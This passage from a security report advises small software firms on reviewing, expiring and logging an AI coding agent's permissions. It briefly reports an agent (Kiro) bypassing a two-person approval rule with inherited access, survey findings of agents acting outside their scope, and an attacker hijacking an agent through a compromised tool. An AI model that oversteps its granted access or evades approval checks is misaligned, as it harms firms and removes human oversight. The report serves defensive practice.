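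After making the changes, the reviewer tests the agent's usual work, including anything that runs overnight or at the end of the month. The reviewer also checks that the old access has stopped working. Deleting a token from a file leaves every other copy usable, so the reviewer has to revoke the token at the service that issued it.

If testing takes half an hour and two of the 11 changes each break something that takes 15 minutes to fix, the whole review takes two hours and 12 minutes. Four reviews a year would take just under nine hours, well within the four hours a month that the earlier estimate allowed for maintaining the limits. The first review will take longer because somebody has to make the list.

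The repairs need care because a reviewer in a hurry may restore the old grant or create a broader one, as administrators often did in the forum cases that Xu and colleagues studied.

Asking the owner about each grant also gets old access removed much sooner. If reviews happen every 90 days and tasks end at random times, an unneeded grant lasts about 45 days on average when the owner reports that the task is over. If the reviewer removes only grants that have gone unused for 60 days, the average is 105 days, because most grants haven't been unused that long at the first review after the task ends and so remain until the next one.

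A firm that can't spare two hours should start with the grants that could allow the most damage. If six of the 24 let an agent change live systems or read customer data, checking those six takes 18 minutes.

### Finding drift in dated settings

To find out whether an agent's access has drifted, the firm has to compare dated copies of the list and settings.

A widening is any change that lets the agent do something new, or do something without asking that used to require approval. A narrowing is the reverse. Suppose the invoicing firm had eight grants in place at the start of March and compares its records from then to the end of August, just before the review. In this example, every widening adds one grant and every narrowing removes one.

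| Period | Widenings | Narrowings | Widenings without a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| May–June | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| July–August | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **18** | **2** | **11** |

The total tripled from eight to 24, but that alone doesn't show drift, since the firm may have given the agent three times as much work. The missing reasons are stronger evidence. One in four widenings had no recorded reason in the first two months, compared with seven out of eight in the last two. The low number of narrowings is also suspicious, because some of the 18 grants were presumably for temporary jobs.

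The counts have several weaknesses. A rule that lets an agent reformat code counts as much as one that lets it run any program, so the firm should mark any expansion of access that affects live systems, customer data or credentials. A missing reason may only mean that somebody forgot to write it down. If the firm makes a reason compulsory, people may start typing uninformative entries such as "needed for work".

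Comparing settings files also misses changes that vendors and connected services make, so each dated copy should include the software version, the mode in use and the tools each connection offers.

No published study appears to have tested whether such counts predict accidents, so there is no basis for setting a safe maximum. The counts are still useful for checking whether anyone decided on the total, since people's memories are a poor guide to that.

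### Expiry dates

Automatic expiry reverses the usual default, so that access ends unless somebody acts to keep it. Android 11 introduced a version of this for phone apps, which resets an app's permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months. In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend the feature to phones running versions as old as Android 6.

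This shows that automatic expiry can work on a huge scale, but not how much harm it prevents. People may not know about it, since none of the users or developers in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* mentioned Android's automatic checks. That could be an advantage, because the feature doesn't depend on anyone remembering it.

Android's rule would do little for an agent that a firm uses every day, because it applies only when a person stops using the app altogether. An app that someone opens daily can keep a permission it hasn't needed for a year. The firm would need to set an expiry date on each permission.

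Expiry can also interrupt necessary work. Google exempted some apps, such as those companies use to administer devices, and let developers ask users to switch the reset off, according to 9to5Google. A phone's user is usually there to grant the permission again, but an agent that prepares a report at 3 a.m. may fail because nobody is there to restore its access.

At the invoicing firm, a rule that ended all access after 60 days without use would have removed the six unneeded grants without any review. It would also have removed the login for restoring backups, and the firm might not have noticed until it needed to recover lost data. That login needs a named owner and a regular test instead. For most other tokens, expiry is the best supported of the measures here, because an expired token is useless even to someone who has stolen it, though how many accidents expiry prevents is unknown.

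### Version control, a second person and a near-miss log

Keeping the agent's settings in Git lets a team compare settings from different dates with almost no effort. The benefit is mostly inferred, since there seems to be no direct evidence that teams with such records grant less access.

The rules that developers save by clicking "don't ask again" are usually in local files outside the shared record, so the firm has to check those files for passwords and then copy them too. An agent that can edit the record could change it by mistake or because of a hostile instruction, so the official copy should be somewhere the agent can read but not write.

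Requiring a second person's consent could help because that person isn't waiting for the task to finish. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 18 expansions of access at the invoicing firm would have taken three hours over six months. Requiring consent only for access to live systems, customer data and credentials would take much less time.

Amazon normally required two people to approve a production change, but Kiro bypassed the rule with access it had inherited from an engineer. A five-person firm could easily have the same problem if the developer who needs approval already has the administrator's password. The rule works only if the second person holds the credential or controls the setting.

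Even then, the second person may approve without looking. Wang and colleagues note that checkpoints can turn into automatic approvals, and Anthropic's experiment with testers gives little reason to expect someone in a hurry to read closely. Requiring a second person's consent is plausible advice, but there is no direct evidence for it from small teams using agents. A founder who works alone could wait until the next morning before granting anything that affects live systems, to at least separate the decision from the task.

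Each entry in a near-miss log needs only a few lines on what the agent did, which permission allowed it, what prevented harm, and what the firm changed afterwards. If only luck prevented harm, the firm should treat the event much as it would an accident.

This might help because, in experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, people took more risks after a near miss that they saw as a success, though the experiments didn't test logs. Large companies seem to have near misses to record. According to TechInformed, 36% of the 202 decision-makers surveyed reported that an agent had acted outside its scope but somebody caught it before it had a material effect.

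A small firm will miss many such events, because only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged their agents' actions. An empty near-miss log is therefore weak evidence of safety. The log is most useful during the quarterly review, when an entry gives the reviewer a specific reason to narrow a grant that otherwise seems to work well.

### Whether a small firm can follow official guidance

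The most detailed government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one scenario, which closely resembles the problem of outdated access, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and evaluates the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

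The agencies recommend more than 100 practices for government, critical infrastructure and industry. About 60 are in the parts for organizations that deploy and operate agents. A five-person firm can't follow all of them, but it can adapt several of the most relevant.

| Official advice | Version for a five-person firm |
|---|---|
| Keep a registry of agents and compare it with those in use | Check the list of grants every quarter |
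| Replace permanent credentials with ones that expire | Set end dates wherever a service allows it |
| Log changes in privileges and audit them for drift | Compare dated copies of the settings |
| Require human approval before an agent deletes critical records | Give the agent a database account that can't delete |
| Assign responsibility for errors | Put one person's name beside each agent |
| Make agents prove that their code is unmodified | Rely on the vendor |

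The last row is typical of the advice a small firm can't follow by itself. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems and regular tests by people who imitate attackers. A vendor could build some of this into its product, but a firm with no security staff would struggle even to check whether the vendor had done so.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. A small software company may find this hard to accept, because the advice could rule out much of the work the agent was bought for, such as repairing code that handles customers' invoices. More practically for a small firm, the agencies also support increasing an agent's access in stages, provided the organization keeps evaluating the agent and reduces its access after failures.

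Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published shorter interim advice on August 20, 2026. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC recommends a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, named responsibility and regular checks that the agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk. It also advises organizations to make sure they can stop an agent immediately. The list of grants would help with this too if each entry linked to the page for revoking that grant.

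Government advice written for small businesses is less helpful on this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate produced a guide with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business association. It recommends limiting access by role and regularly reviewing processes that use AI, but its nine-item checklist is mostly about what information a business shares with an AI tool, whether the vendor is trustworthy and how staff check the answers. No item covers what the tool can change or when somebody will take its access away.

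That emphasis makes sense for a shop that uses a chatbot, but a software team with a coding agent could add a tenth item: "I know what each AI tool can change, and I have set a date to check again."
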